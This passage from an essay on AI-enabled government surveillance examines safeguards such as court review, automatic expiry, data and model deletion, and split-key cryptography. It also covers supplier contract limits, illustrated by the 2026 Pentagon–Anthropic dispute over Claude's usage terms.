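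But errors are an unreliable protection. They hurt innocent people first, they become rarer as the software improves, and a frightened government may tolerate them. The people who check the alerts may not check them carefully. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, examined six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States and Britain to China and Russia. They found that human oversight can exist on paper while users ignore it. They chose systems with enough public documentation to study, so their cases can't show how common the problem is.

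Courts can stop automated systems in ordinary times. In February 2020 a court in The Hague halted a Dutch program that combined government records to predict welfare fraud, partly because outsiders could not check how it worked. But judges might have hesitated to halt a counterterrorism system after a bombing.

Budgets also limit surveillance, but less each year. Rozenshtein reports that 20 people using the Pentagon's video analysis software can do work that once took 2,000. If each analyst costs, for illustration, $150,000 a year, the payroll drops from $300 million to $3 million. A legislature would have to approve $300 million openly, but an agency might find $3 million in its existing budget.

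The most hopeful reply is that overseers can use AI too. The FBI improperly searched Section 702 data more than 278,000 times in 2020 and early 2021, according to a US court opinion released in 2023. Human reviewers can read only a sample of such searches, but software could examine every one the day it was made. Forethought recommends giving legislators and auditors access to powerful AI for this reason. These overseers would also need the search logs, which the executive holds, and the will to act on what they found. Rozenshtein warns that technical expertise does not create that will.

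### Safeguards designed for AI systems

Automatic expiry is the most familiar proposal. Rozenshtein suggests ending emergencies after 30 or 60 days unless they are renewed, although he doubts that Congress could override the president's likely veto. Ending a legal power may not stop the software, since collection continued after Section 702 expired. A stronger rule would require shutting down the system and deleting its data, along with any model trained on that data.

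Governments have tried some of these safeguards. Australia's law on its COVID-19 tracing app made it a crime to use the data for other purposes and required officials to delete the central records once the health minister declared the app unnecessary. The minister did so in August 2022, but the deletion depended on his decision. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a photo app company delete facial recognition models built with users' pictures, so a regulator can order a model deleted. Such orders have not become routine for police or intelligence agencies. France set an end date for its Olympic video software and then sought to postpone that date.

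Other proposals would let an independent body refuse or revoke permission. Since February 2025, European Union law has allowed police to use live facial recognition in public places only for a few serious purposes, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In urgent cases, the police may start first and apply within 24 hours, but if they are refused they must stop at once and delete the results. The law exempts military and national security systems, which a government would probably use most in an emergency. Sania and colleagues found that elsewhere, too, formal oversight often did not reach centralized systems run by security and military institutions.

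Voters can themselves weaken safeguards on surveillance, as they did in San Francisco. A 2019 ordinance required city departments to get elected supervisors' approval before using new surveillance technology. In March 2024, after several years of public worry about crime, voters approved a measure that lets the police use new tools for up to a year before they submit a policy for approval.

Bostrom suggests a technical version of these safeguards, which he calls "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to consent before a surveillance system could run, and each official would see only the information needed for the task. In *Security without Dystopia*, Eric Drexler adds that AI could search raw data inside a secure environment and report only the relevant evidence. Overseers could restrict access if they found abuse.

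Cryptographers can build the consent rule with a method called secret sharing. Suppose the key that unlocks the data is the number 7, and a court, a parliamentary committee and the police must hold it so that any two can unlock the data but none can do so alone. An engineer draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives each body one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points fix the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. A single point fits endless lines, so it does not reveal the key. (Real systems use very large numbers and a form of clock arithmetic, so that one share reveals nothing at all.)

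A 2016 British surveillance law created a legal equivalent of a split key by requiring a judge to approve interception warrants that a minister has signed. Employers in Boston have used a related cryptographic technique to calculate the pay gap between men and women without showing one another their payrolls. Mass surveillance would be much harder to safeguard this way. The cryptography protects the key, but a government could still build a second system without a split key, or arrest the judge who holds a share, as Turkey arrested judges in 2016.

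The remaining proposal would limit which orders government AI will obey. Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law, dividing control of military systems among several officials, buying military AI from more than one supplier and forbidding its use for partisan ends. It also recommends writing limits into contracts, reasoning that a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own.

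The Pentagon tested that reasoning in 2026. Anthropic allowed national security uses of its AI model Claude, but its contract terms banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses, and the company refused. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

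The courts split over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech. The article was published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed briefs on Anthropic's side. The judge left open whether limits on the use of a technology are themselves protected speech, and her ruling let the Pentagon drop Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate supply chain risk designation under a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk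 (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

The Pentagon could not rewrite its supplier's terms, but it could stop using that supplier. A supplier's limits bind a government only if every capable supplier insists on them, and no supplier can refuse the use of a model that anyone can download. A law would bind the government more firmly. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Congress was still working on the bill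 in early December. Even if the provision becomes law, a rule about lethal force would not cover software that monitors a city's cameras or stops a family's benefits.
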